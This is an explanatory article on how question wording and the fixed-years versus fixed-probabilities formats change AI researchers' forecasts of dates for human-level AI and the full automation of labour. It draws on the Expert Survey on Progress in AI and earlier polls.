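# How question wording and the 10/50/90 format shape researchers' forecasts of AI dates

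## How a date is asked for as a set of probabilities

Statements such as "experts expect human-level AI by the 2040s" usually come from surveys in which artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate when some milestone will arrive. The organisers then reduce the answers to a headline year. The research group AI Impacts ran one large series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50% year was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, reports both figures.

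Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts computed the headline year, 2042, from all of those pairs.

### A date forecast is a curve

A forecaster who names a single year leaves out how sure she is. A full forecast gives, for every year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Plotted against time, these probabilities form the cumulative distribution, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the number of years from now until the event. The curve never goes down, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. To find a percentile, we start with a probability and use the curve to find the year. The 10th percentile is the year at which the curve reaches 10%, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the year at which it reaches 50%.

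An invented forecaster, Ana, answers 5, 20 and 50 years to the questions about 10%, 50% and 90%. She gives the event a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes longer. That puts 40% of her probability between years 5 and 20 and another 40% between years 20 and 50. The range from year 5 to year 50 therefore holds 80%, not 90%, because the 90% in the last question includes the 10% she placed before year 5. If forecasters like Ana are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen, about eight in ten such ranges will contain the true date.

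Ana's curve is lopsided. She spreads the 40% of probability just below her median over 15 years and the 40% just above it over 30, and her last 10% has no end date. Forecasts of distant events tend to have this long right tail because the event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late.

When a forecast has a long tail, "the expected date" can mean at least three things. One smooth curve, a gamma distribution with shape 1.6 and scale 15.6 years, comes within a percentage point of all three of Ana's answers. It peaks at about year 9, her single most likely year. Her median is year 20, and her mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, is about year 25. The mean is very sensitive to the tail. If the latest tenth of her probability moved 500 years later, the mean would rise from 25 to 75 but her three answers would still be 5, 20 and 50, so an analyst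 who had only those answers could not tell the two distributions apart.

The word "median" has a second use in this literature, because survey reports often take the median of the forecasters' individual median years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% probability to 2030 or earlier. The median expert is the one in the middle when the panel is sorted by answer, and the 50% describes that one person's uncertainty.

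### The same curve from the other side

The 10/50/90 question uses the fixed-probabilities format, in which the organisers name the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. In the fixed-years format, the respondent instead gives probabilities for years the organisers have chosen, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

The choice of format makes no difference to a coherent forecaster, one whose answers could all come from a single probability distribution. If someone asks Ana about 5, 20 and 50 years, she has to say 10%, 50% and 90% to be coherent. In practice the named years rarely fall exactly on a respondent's own percentiles, and then coherence only limits each answer to a range. Ana's earlier answers allow anything from 10% to 50% for year 10, and anything from 50% to 90% for year 40. (The smooth curve above gives 23% and 82%.) But if she says 30% for year 20, no single curve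 can fit both sets of answers, because her earlier answers put her median at year 20 and the new one puts it later.

The first ESPAI report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), calls the two formats "logically equivalent" except that they sample different points on the curve, but adds that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. In the 2023 round, the 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years ahead in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years ahead in the fixed-years format, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

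### The wording of the ESPAI questions

AI Impacts has published the form that respondents filled in for the 2022 round as *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Its first milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

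The fixed-probabilities version of the question begins "How many years until you expect" and has three boxes, the first for "a 10% probability of HLMI existing". The fixed-years version begins "How likely is it that HLMI exists" and has boxes for 10, 20 and 40 years.

The other milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The same instructions about juries and feasibility apply. Respondents put FAOL decades later than the date when machines can do every task, even though one might expect such machines to be able to do every job too.

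The two blocks also differ in small ways. The HLMI block gives bare percentages, while the occupations block calls 10% a "small chance", 50% an "even chance" and 90% a "high chance". "The fixed-years format" covers several slightly different questions, because the years are 10, 20 and 40 in the HLMI block and 10, 20 and 50 in the occupations block, and Grace and colleagues list 10, 25 and 50 for the 2016 survey.

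### From "when?" to three percentages

Polls about machine intelligence are much older than this format. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach computing with adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. Head counts would also fit the median answer of 50 years, or 2022, reported in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 such polls.

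Several later polls also asked for a date without a probability. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was 2085 in Bainbridge's 2005 poll of 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, and between 2030 and 2050 in Klein's 2007 poll of 888 people. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted on when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

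Such answers are hard to interpret. AI Impacts suggests that people may have had something like the 50% year in mind, but says this is unclear. Ana could honestly answer 9, 20 or 25 to a plain "when?", and perhaps 5 or less to a question about the earliest date. People who all shared Ana's beliefs could therefore appear to disagree by decades.

The three-percentage question removes that ambiguity. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel used it in 2009 with 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with broad, human-like competence. From their survey, AI Impacts uses the answers about when a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. They asked about human-level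 machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress.

Alexander Kruel interviewed experts individually, from 2011 until probably 2012. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees, of whom only 20 gave a full set of numbers. His wording varied a little between interviews, but he essentially asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe. That target is narrower than human-level ability across the board, so one would expect earlier dates. The median answers were early, at 2025, 2035 and 2070.

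Müller and Bostrom followed in 2012 and 2013 with an online questionnaire to four groups: two sets of conference participants, the members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 answered. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. ESPAI uses the same term for a much harder milestone, in which machines beat human workers at every task and at lower cost.

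| Survey | People | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 with full answers | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

All the years in the table are medians across fairly small groups of respondents, who were surveyed more than a decade ago. AGI enthusiasts are well represented among them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the AGI groups supplied over 40% of Müller and Bostrom's answers. Three of the four 10% years have passed, but this is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because each gave a 90% chance that the AI in question would not exist by then.

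ESPAI adopted the 10/50/90 question in 2016, tightened the definition, and added the fixed-years format as a second way of asking. Its years for a 50% chance of HLMI are 2061 in the first round, 2060 in 2022 (originally published as 2059), 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves and read the year off the average. These years do not belong in the table because they are not medians of individual answers.

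### Who answers ESPAI, and which version they get

The organisers write to every author they can reach from a fixed set of publication venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 the venues were the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted (21%) replied. From 2023 the list covered six venues, and Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents that year. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

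Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes the precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. The invitation is vague (in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress"). The team pays respondents and tests its questions on people who explain how they interpret them while answering. The 2023 response rate was 15%, which Grace considers typical or high for this kind of survey. The sample still represents people who publish at these venues, not the whole field. Portfolio reports the organisers' warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

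Each respondent answers only a randomly assigned part of the questionnaire, so in 2023 the HLMI question had 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. Half the respondents, chosen at random, get fixed probabilities and the other half get fixed years. Each person keeps the same format throughout to avoid confusion.

This makes ESPAI an experiment as well as a poll. Respondents are assigned a format at random, so the two halves should hold the same beliefs on average, and a gap between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from how the question was asked. Because nobody answers in both formats, ESPAI can show that the two halves' answers are inconsistent with each other, but not that any one researcher's answers are.

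### Beliefs that do not fit into three years

Suppose a researcher gives a 15% chance that HLMI will never exist. Her cumulative probability approaches 85% but never exceeds it, so she can name a year for 10% and a year for 50%, but not for 90%. Her mean date does not exist either, since some of her probability is not assigned to any date. The 2022 fixed-probabilities form for HLMI had three boxes marked "years" and no way to enter "never". She could leave the last box blank, type an enormous number, or adjust her answer to something that looked reasonable.

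Some surveys have let respondents answer "never". Sandberg and Bostrom told respondents that they were free to do so, and Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box next to a menu of years that ran up to 5000. Two people ticked the box for the 10% question (1.2% of respondents), seven for the 50% question (4.1%) and 28 for the 90% question (16.5%). A tick at 90% means only that the person's total probability of HLMI ever arriving is below 90%, and most of the 28 evidently still gave it at least even odds.

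Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. They appear to have left them out of the medians too, and if so, the published 90% year of 2075 is the median of 142 people's answers. If the 28 "never" answers are counted as later than any date, only about 71 of 170 respondents (42%) gave a 90% year of 2075 or earlier, so the median for the whole group is later.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 without offering a "never" option. Of the 164 complete responses, 15 contained at least one answer above 5,000 years. The researchers read these answers as "never", as some respondents confirmed in the comments, and dropped them from the numerical analysis. All 15 respondents gave such an answer for AI that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, but only five did for 50% of tasks. Here too, dropping them makes the remaining group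 look more confident than the full one.

The fixed-years format handles "never" better, but not fully. The researcher who puts 15% on "never" can truthfully write 80% for 50 years ahead. But the analyst cannot tell how much of the remaining 20% means "never" and how much means "after year 50". A fitted gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it counts her 15% chance of "never" as a chance of a late date.

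Three points also give little information about the shape of the curve between them. A researcher might think that current methods will either reach the milestone within ten years or fail, in which case the field will need at least sixty. If she splits her probability evenly between the two, any number of years from 10 to 60 is a correct answer to the 50% question. An answer such as 30 falls in a period when she is sure the field won't reach the milestone.

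## Survey experiments on asking for years or for probabilities

In every ESPAI round with published results by format, the two random halves of the sample gave different forecasts. Researchers asked for probabilities at given years put human-level AI later than those asked for years at given probabilities. *Chance date bias*, by AI Impacts, the group behind ESPAI, names the pattern and calls the evidence for it "modest". The name is a little misleading, since a gap between two formats doesn't show which of them is biased.

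### The gap from 2016 to 2023

The organisers saw the effect while preparing the 2016 survey, when they tested questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. These workers' answers also implied later dates when the questions fixed the years and asked for probabilities. AI Impacts publishes no figures for the pilot on that page, so the pilot supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

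Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of question format on the 2016 responses. They related the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date for HLMI to the format and to the person's region of undergraduate study, gender, seniority and citations. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.341, which means that people given that format expected a wait about 29% shorter (e^−0.341 ≈ 0.71). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.168, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 49%. The difference by region was larger. People who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected a wait almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

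*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of authors from the same two machine-learning conferences. Its milestone was easier than ESPAI's because machines had to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them. The fixed horizons were 10, 20 and 50 years, and 289 people gave usable forecasts.

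Zhang and colleagues report that fixed probabilities made timelines "57% shorter", but that figure seems to be a slip. The coefficient in their regression is −0.570, again on the logarithm of the years, and e^−0.570 is about 0.57. The timelines were therefore 57% as long, or 43% shorter, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 61%. The researchers also warn that none of their significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study tests many variables. This warning matters less for format than for the other predictors, because they assigned format at random and already knew from 2016 which direction to expect.

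They also put ESPAI's own HLMI question to a small group who had answered it in 2016, keeping each person in the same format. The 27 people asked for the year at which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years away. The other 22 were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 10%.

In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues again found later dates under fixed years than under fixed probabilities. The gap was clearest for HLMI in 2023, when the 50% point was 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 under fixed years. About 850 people answered in each format, and combining the two formats gave 24 years. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports only the combined year.

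The combined HLMI forecast fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Question format is unlikely to explain this drop, even though the gap between the formats is larger, at 17 years. Both rounds split respondents evenly between the formats, and Grace and colleagues still found a significant drop when they looked only at the fixed-probabilities answers. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

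The figures of 29%, 43% and 50% are weak evidence that the effect grows over time, because the first two intervals overlap widely and the last figure compares two aggregate curves, while the others compare individuals.

### The raw answers of 2023

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves that the analysts fitted to people's answers. One might suspect the fitting of causing some of the difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers that respondents typed in. These are the medians:

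| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: probability by each year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years, 50% at 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 years, 10% at 50 years |

For HLMI, the 50% date is 20 years away in one column and 40 in the other, so the twofold difference is present before any curve fitting.

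A median of years and a median of probabilities can be compared on the same graph. Suppose everyone in a group gives coherent answers. If half of them put their 50% date at year 20 or sooner, that same half must give year 20 a probability of at least 50%, so the median probability for year 20 is 50%. Two random halves of one coherent population should therefore produce six points that lie on a single curve, apart from sampling error.

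The six HLMI points are not all consistent with one another. The medians from the fixed-probabilities half are the same as the three answers of Ana, the invented forecaster, but the fixed-years half gave 30% for year 20, which can't be reconciled with those answers.

The other two points fit Ana's answers only if the curve has an unlikely shape. The fixed-years half gave 50% at year 40, the lowest value her answers allow. To pass through that point, the curve would have to stay flat from year 20 to year 40 and then climb from 50% to 90% in ten years. HLMI would then have no chance of arriving in the 2040s and 2050s and a large chance soon after. The fixed-years answer of 10% at year 10 is also the lowest allowed, and it requires a curve that doesn't rise between year 5 and year 10.

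Medians summarize these answers better than means, because years have no upper limit and a few enormous answers can greatly raise the mean. In the fixed-probabilities half, the mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. In the fixed-years half, answers must fall between 0% and 100%, and the mean and median were within 15 percentage points of each other at all three dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a smaller gap in years among AI researchers who guessed their colleagues' forecasts. Their mean year was 2074 and their median about 2050, while their mean probability for a fixed date was 44% and their median 50%.

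### How many researchers "expect" a milestone

Reports on surveys often give the share of researchers who expect something by a certain year. Question format affects that share too. One example is the 2023 ESPAI question about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people, for which the fixed years were 2033, 2043 and 2073.

A respondent should count as expecting the milestone by 2043 if they think it has at least a 50% chance of happening by then. In the fixed-probabilities half, these are the people whose 50% date is 2043 or sooner. Adamczewski finds that 2043 is the 85th percentile of the answers to the 50% question, so about 85% of that half qualify. In the fixed-years half, the median probability given for 2043 was exactly 50%, so only about half qualify.

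Depending on which question format she looked at, a journalist could accurately report that 85% of researchers expect retail sales to be automated by 2043, or that only about half do. Chance can't account for this 35-point difference. 774 people answered these questions, about 390 in each format, so the standard error of the difference is around 3 points.

The result for the later date, 2073, is similar. Respondents in the fixed-years half gave it a median probability of 90%. In the fixed-probabilities half, more than 85% of respondents put their 90% date before 2073. If the formats were equivalent, more than 85% of the fixed-years half should also have given 2073 at least a 90% chance.

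The two question formats produce very different forecasts, but people asked in the same format disagree even more. Among people asked about fixed years, the middle half gave probabilities from 30% to 90% for 2043, and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%.

### A shift, a stretch or a flatter curve

Asking for probabilities at fixed years moves the median HLMI dates later, but not all by the same number of years. The 10% date moves by 5 years, from year 5 to year 10, and the 50% date by 20 years, from year 20 to year 40.

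Both dates double, however, which suggests that the curve is stretched, with every percentile multiplied by the same factor. The remaining fixed-years answer offers a rough check. Ana's smooth curve reaches 23% in year 10, so stretching it by a factor of two would put 23% in year 20. The half of respondents asked about fixed years said 30%, which is fairly close. The 90% level can't be checked because the form stopped at year 40, by which point the median respondent had reached only 50%.

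For FAOL, the 10% date is 40 years away under fixed probabilities and 50 under fixed years, a factor of 1.25 rather than two. A single curve could pass through all six medians if it stayed flat between those two dates. This doesn't show that FAOL forecasts are nearly immune to format, because the fixed-years medians stop at 10%. They contain no information about the 50% and 90% dates, where the gap between formats for HLMI is widest in years.

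Adamczewski's tables also give the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, which allow the two halves to be compared at higher probabilities. The halves agree well at the low end, where at least 15% of people in each gave FAOL a 10% chance or more within ten years. They differ at the high end. In the fixed-probabilities half, at least 15% of people put their 90% date within 35 years, but in the fixed-years half, no more than about 15% gave a probability above 60%, even for 50 years ahead.

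If the two formats agree at low probabilities but differ at high ones, the fixed-years curve would be flatter, starting to rise at about the same time as the fixed-probabilities curve but taking longer to reach the top. AI Impacts noticed this in the 2016 medians for occupations and HLMI, describing one format's curves as "consistently a little flatter" than the other's.

Zhang and colleagues reprint the 2016 answers for narrower milestones, some of which show the same pattern. For beating professional game testers at all Atari games, the median 50% date under fixed probabilities was 10 years away and the median 90% date 17.5 years. Under fixed years, the median probability was also 50% at 10 years, but only 60% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years. For writing simple Python code, the 50% dates again agree at 10 years, while 90% comes at 20 years under fixed probabilities and 50 under fixed years.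 If the format stretched the whole curve, the 50% dates would have moved too. Only 17 to 19 people were in each group, and they mostly answered in round numbers, so a median can easily jump by several years.

The HLMI medians are roughly twice as far in the future with fixed years as with fixed probabilities, but a flatter curve better describes the difference for FAOL and some of the milestones. Halving the time until a date forecast in a fixed-years survey, or doubling it for a fixed-probabilities survey, therefore can't be relied on to give the result the other format would have produced.

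### The same milestones with nearer years

Part of the effect may depend on which years the question offers. In 2016 the fixed dates for narrow milestones were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked about many of the same milestones but offered dates 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, so the 10-year date was the nearest option in 2016 and the furthest in 2019. The table gives median answers for four of the milestones.

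| Milestone | 2016: years to 50% | 2016: chance within 10 years | 2019: years to 50% | 2019: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | 10 | 85% |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | 10 | 80% |
| Matching the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | 12.5 | 50% |
| Simple Python code | 10 | 50% | 10 | 70% |

The history essay is the most extreme case. In 2016 fixed years produced later forecasts, as they usually do. People given fixed probabilities put the 50% date 7 years away, while people given fixed years gave only a 25% chance within 10 years. In 2019 fixed years produced much earlier forecasts instead. People given fixed probabilities put the 50% date 10 years away, but people given fixed years gave an 85% chance by that date.

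The reversal also appears in milestones other than the essay. Each milestone's fixed-probabilities medians imply a range of possible probabilities for year 10, which can be compared with the fixed-years median for that year. In 2016, the fixed-years median was below this range for 12 of 20 milestones, above it for two and within it for six. In 2019, it was below the range for three of 20 milestones, above it for seven and within it for ten.

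The surveys also differ in other ways. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public, which should if anything come later. The essay milestone was a high-school essay in 2016 and a college essay in 2019. Opinions about AI also changed in between. But these differences apply to both formats, so they don't easily explain why the gap between the formats shrank or changed sign. The nearness of the milestones doesn't explain it either, since many of the same milestones showed the usual gap in 2016. The 2019 respondents did show the usual gap for human-level AI, where the form listed 10, 20 and 50 years.

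The most obvious explanation is the choice of years on the form. People may treat the years they see as a hint about what is reasonable, and give a middling probability to a middling date. This is a guess that the AI surveys alone can't confirm, because the groups are small (between 11 and 29 people for most milestones) and no survey has yet randomised the years. If it is right, the rule that fixed years give later dates would hold for forms that offer distant years but could fail for forms that offer near ones.

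### What random assignment settles

Even with random assignment, the gap could partly reflect who chose to answer, since one format might put off a certain kind of person. This can have had only a slight effect in 2023, as Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw a question answered it. If 10% of each half had skipped the question in the retail example, and all of them would have answered in whatever way narrows the gap, the shares would still be about 77% and 55%. Nonresponse is a bigger concern in the 2019 survey, where 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions, partly because a technical error had left some of the questions out.

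The two formats also differ in more than one way. Respondents in the fixed-years half see particular dates and type percentages instead of years. They have used this format since the start of the survey, so by the time they reach the FAOL question they have already forecast several single occupations in it, and those answers may influence the next. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences. Separating them requires the laboratory experiments that psychologists have run on simpler quantities.

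Random assignment also doesn't show which format is more accurate. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that the forecasting literature had documented differences between the two formats but offered no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They therefore averaged the two, and ESPAI has kept doing so. In the report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, they count the size of such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general. This seems right, because if a change that shouldn't matter moves the answer by 17 years, at least one of the answers is far off, and possibly both are.

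There is no particular reason to think that the two formats err in opposite directions, which is when averaging them would help. Averaging also makes the headline date depend on how many people get each format. With the even split of 2023, the 50% year for HLMI was 2047. If everyone had received fixed probabilities, it would have been about 2040, and if everyone had received fixed years, about 2057. The surveys from before 2016 that asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates used only fixed probabilities, so their medians of 2035 to 2050 are probably earlier than an ESPAI-style mixture of formats would have given, even apart from their easier definitions.

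## Survey experiments on tasks, occupations and attached conditions

In 2023, changing the format of the HLMI question moved its 50% date by 17 years, and asking about every occupation instead of every task made a difference four times as large. Although AI Impacts also assigns these two questions to different respondents at random, the 50% date for occupations has been more than half a century later than the date for tasks in all four rounds.

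| Survey round | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has nearly halved since 2022, but the wait for HLMI has shrunk even faster, and FAOL is still about four times as far away.

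AI Impacts published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* (2026). The forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer after 2023, and the date for FAOL moved 18 years closer. According to Portfolio, the organisers don't know why the two dates are so far apart, though they suspect that the definitions and the wording contribute. Respondents also gave a median chance of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Wording hardly affected the mean answer to that question, which was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three versions together.

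### Why the two dates should be close

HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, so if doing a whole job counts as a task, HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. A coherent forecaster would then give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving by any given year. The researchers instead gave FAOL a lower probability, and the gap was surprisingly large.

AI Impacts uses the word "task" in this broad way. Its definition of FAOL requires that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task". Grace and colleagues argue that machines that can do every task should be close to doing every job, even if a job is more than the sum of its tasks.

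The gap already appears in the raw 2023 answers, where the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL.

The 69-year gap between the combined forecasts is less reliable. The fixed-years medians for FAOL go no higher than 10%, so most of the curve beyond that point is extrapolation. FAOL forecasts also vary more between survey rounds. From 2016 to 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier, which would be odd if respondents had the same event in mind.

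### Testing the explanations

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that no major disruption holds science back. Someone who expects a catastrophe could therefore give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL without contradicting herself. The raw answers show how likely she would have to consider the catastrophe.

In the fixed-years half, the median chance of HLMI by year 40 was 50%, while the median chance of FAOL was 10% even by year 50. If one person held both views and regarded the milestones as the same event, she would give the event an overall chance of at most 10% by year 40. Because the HLMI forecast assumes no disruption, that overall chance must also be at least 50% multiplied by her probability of no disruption. Her probability of no disruption is therefore at most 20%, so she must be at least 80% sure that something will derail science within 40 years. The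 medians from the fixed-probabilities half lead to the same bound.

That seems far too pessimistic to be the typical view, and a smaller perceived risk of disruption has little effect on the median. If Ana, the invented forecaster with a median of 20 years, saw a 20% chance of a disruption that permanently ended AI progress, her median would move only to about year 26. The missing condition can therefore explain a few years of the gap, but not fifty years.

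Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. Both questions tell respondents to judge feasibility alone, but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. In the preprint of their 2023 report, Grace and colleagues say this misreading seemed possible from their experience of testing questions. A respondent who misread the question this way would add the time that firms, regulators and customers need to change their habits.

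The forecasts for single occupations count against the idea that respondents added decades for adoption. Before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers and retail salespeople, with the same instruction about feasibility. In the combined forecast, both occupations reach 50% well before 2047, the HLMI date. If respondents had been allowing for adoption, these dates should have been late too. The existing data can't rule out that they began to consider adoption only when asked about "all occupations", where a single protected profession could delay the date for a very long time.

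The preprint also suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", in which case their FAOL forecasts would depend more on progress in robotics. The forecast for surgeons fits this explanation because it is later than the one for HLMI. However, the forecast for AI researchers is also later than the one for HLMI, and they do most of their work at a computer. The survey's list of 39 tasks also includes folding laundry, assembling LEGO and wiring a house, which should have reminded at least some respondents that tasks can be physical.

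A more promising idea is that people take a "task" to be something short and well specified. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Several of the tasks are parts of an AI researcher's job, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or fine-tuning a language model. Respondents expected the fine-tuning task to be feasible by 2028 and the whole job about two decades later or more. They may well believe that the hard part of a job is the work outside these tasks, such as choosing a problem or noticing that a project has gone wrong. If so, they didn't count that part when they answered the question about "every task".

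The mathematics forecasts also suggest that respondents read "every task" loosely. The combined 2023 forecast for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, is later than the forecast for HLMI. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, since few people forecast both, and perhaps no human can solve those problems either. Still, anyone reading "every task" strictly would have had to consider such problems.

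Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extending that pace into the future. The median area would get there in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This too is what one would expect if people took "every task" to mean the kind of problem that AI researchers already work on. It is only weak support for that reading, because HLMI as defined depends on the slowest area, while the projection describes a typical one.

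Finally, the questions that came before FAOL may have led respondents to give it a later date. Respondents first forecast when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date it. After dating one of the hardest jobs to automate, they couldn't sensibly give a much earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI respondents weren't asked to look for the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers may be better considered, and the HLMI dates may be too early because respondents didn't consider the difficult cases.

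All FAOL respondents saw the same occupations, so the published answers can't show how the occupations affected their forecasts. The tasks allow a partial test because each respondent forecast four chosen at random by the organisers. Among respondents who forecast tasks before answering the HLMI question, one could check whether those assigned hard tasks gave later HLMI dates than those assigned easy ones. AI Impacts has made the anonymised data public.

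A narrow reading of "task", together with the search for the hardest job, fits the evidence best.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would vary the differences between the two blocks independently. Each respondent would get either the HLMI or the FAOL question, with or without the no-disruption instruction, and with or without the occupation questions beforehand, for a total of eight versions. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions. A sample of that size would give each version about 310 respondents, and the comparison for each difference could use the whole sample, with about 1,240 people on each side.

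If searching for the hardest job affects forecasts, people who have just done it should give later HLMI dates, and people who have not should give earlier FAOL dates. If the condition affects forecasts, people should give later HLMI dates when it is removed from the HLMI question and earlier FAOL dates when it is added to the FAOL question.

Researchers could also test how respondents read "task" by showing half of the HLMI group an extra sentence explaining that a whole job counts as a task, including its physical work and its management. If that half's dates moved most of the way towards the FAOL dates, the original respondents had probably read the word narrowly. To test whether FAOL respondents confuse feasibility with adoption, researchers could ask them for two dates, one for when machines could do every job and one for when they will actually do them. If people do confuse the two,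 the feasibility date should be much earlier than the date people give when they see only the present question.

Some respondents should also answer both the task question and the occupation question, in random order, and then say whether machines that can do every task might still be unable to do some occupation. Those who say yes have two different events in mind, while those who say no but still put FAOL decades later are giving incoherent forecasts. The present design does not separate these groups because no respondent answers both questions.

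### Whether "framing effect" is the right name

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the full-automation result as an example of framing effects. Grace and colleagues say more cautiously that the gap would seem to be a framing effect "insofar as" the two terms refer to the same event, and allow that respondents may see the events as less closely connected.

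A similar disagreement arose on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cited the gap as proof that wording matters, arguing that AI Impacts had "essentially" only replaced one word with another. A co-author of the panel's report agreed that wording matters but replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same thing.

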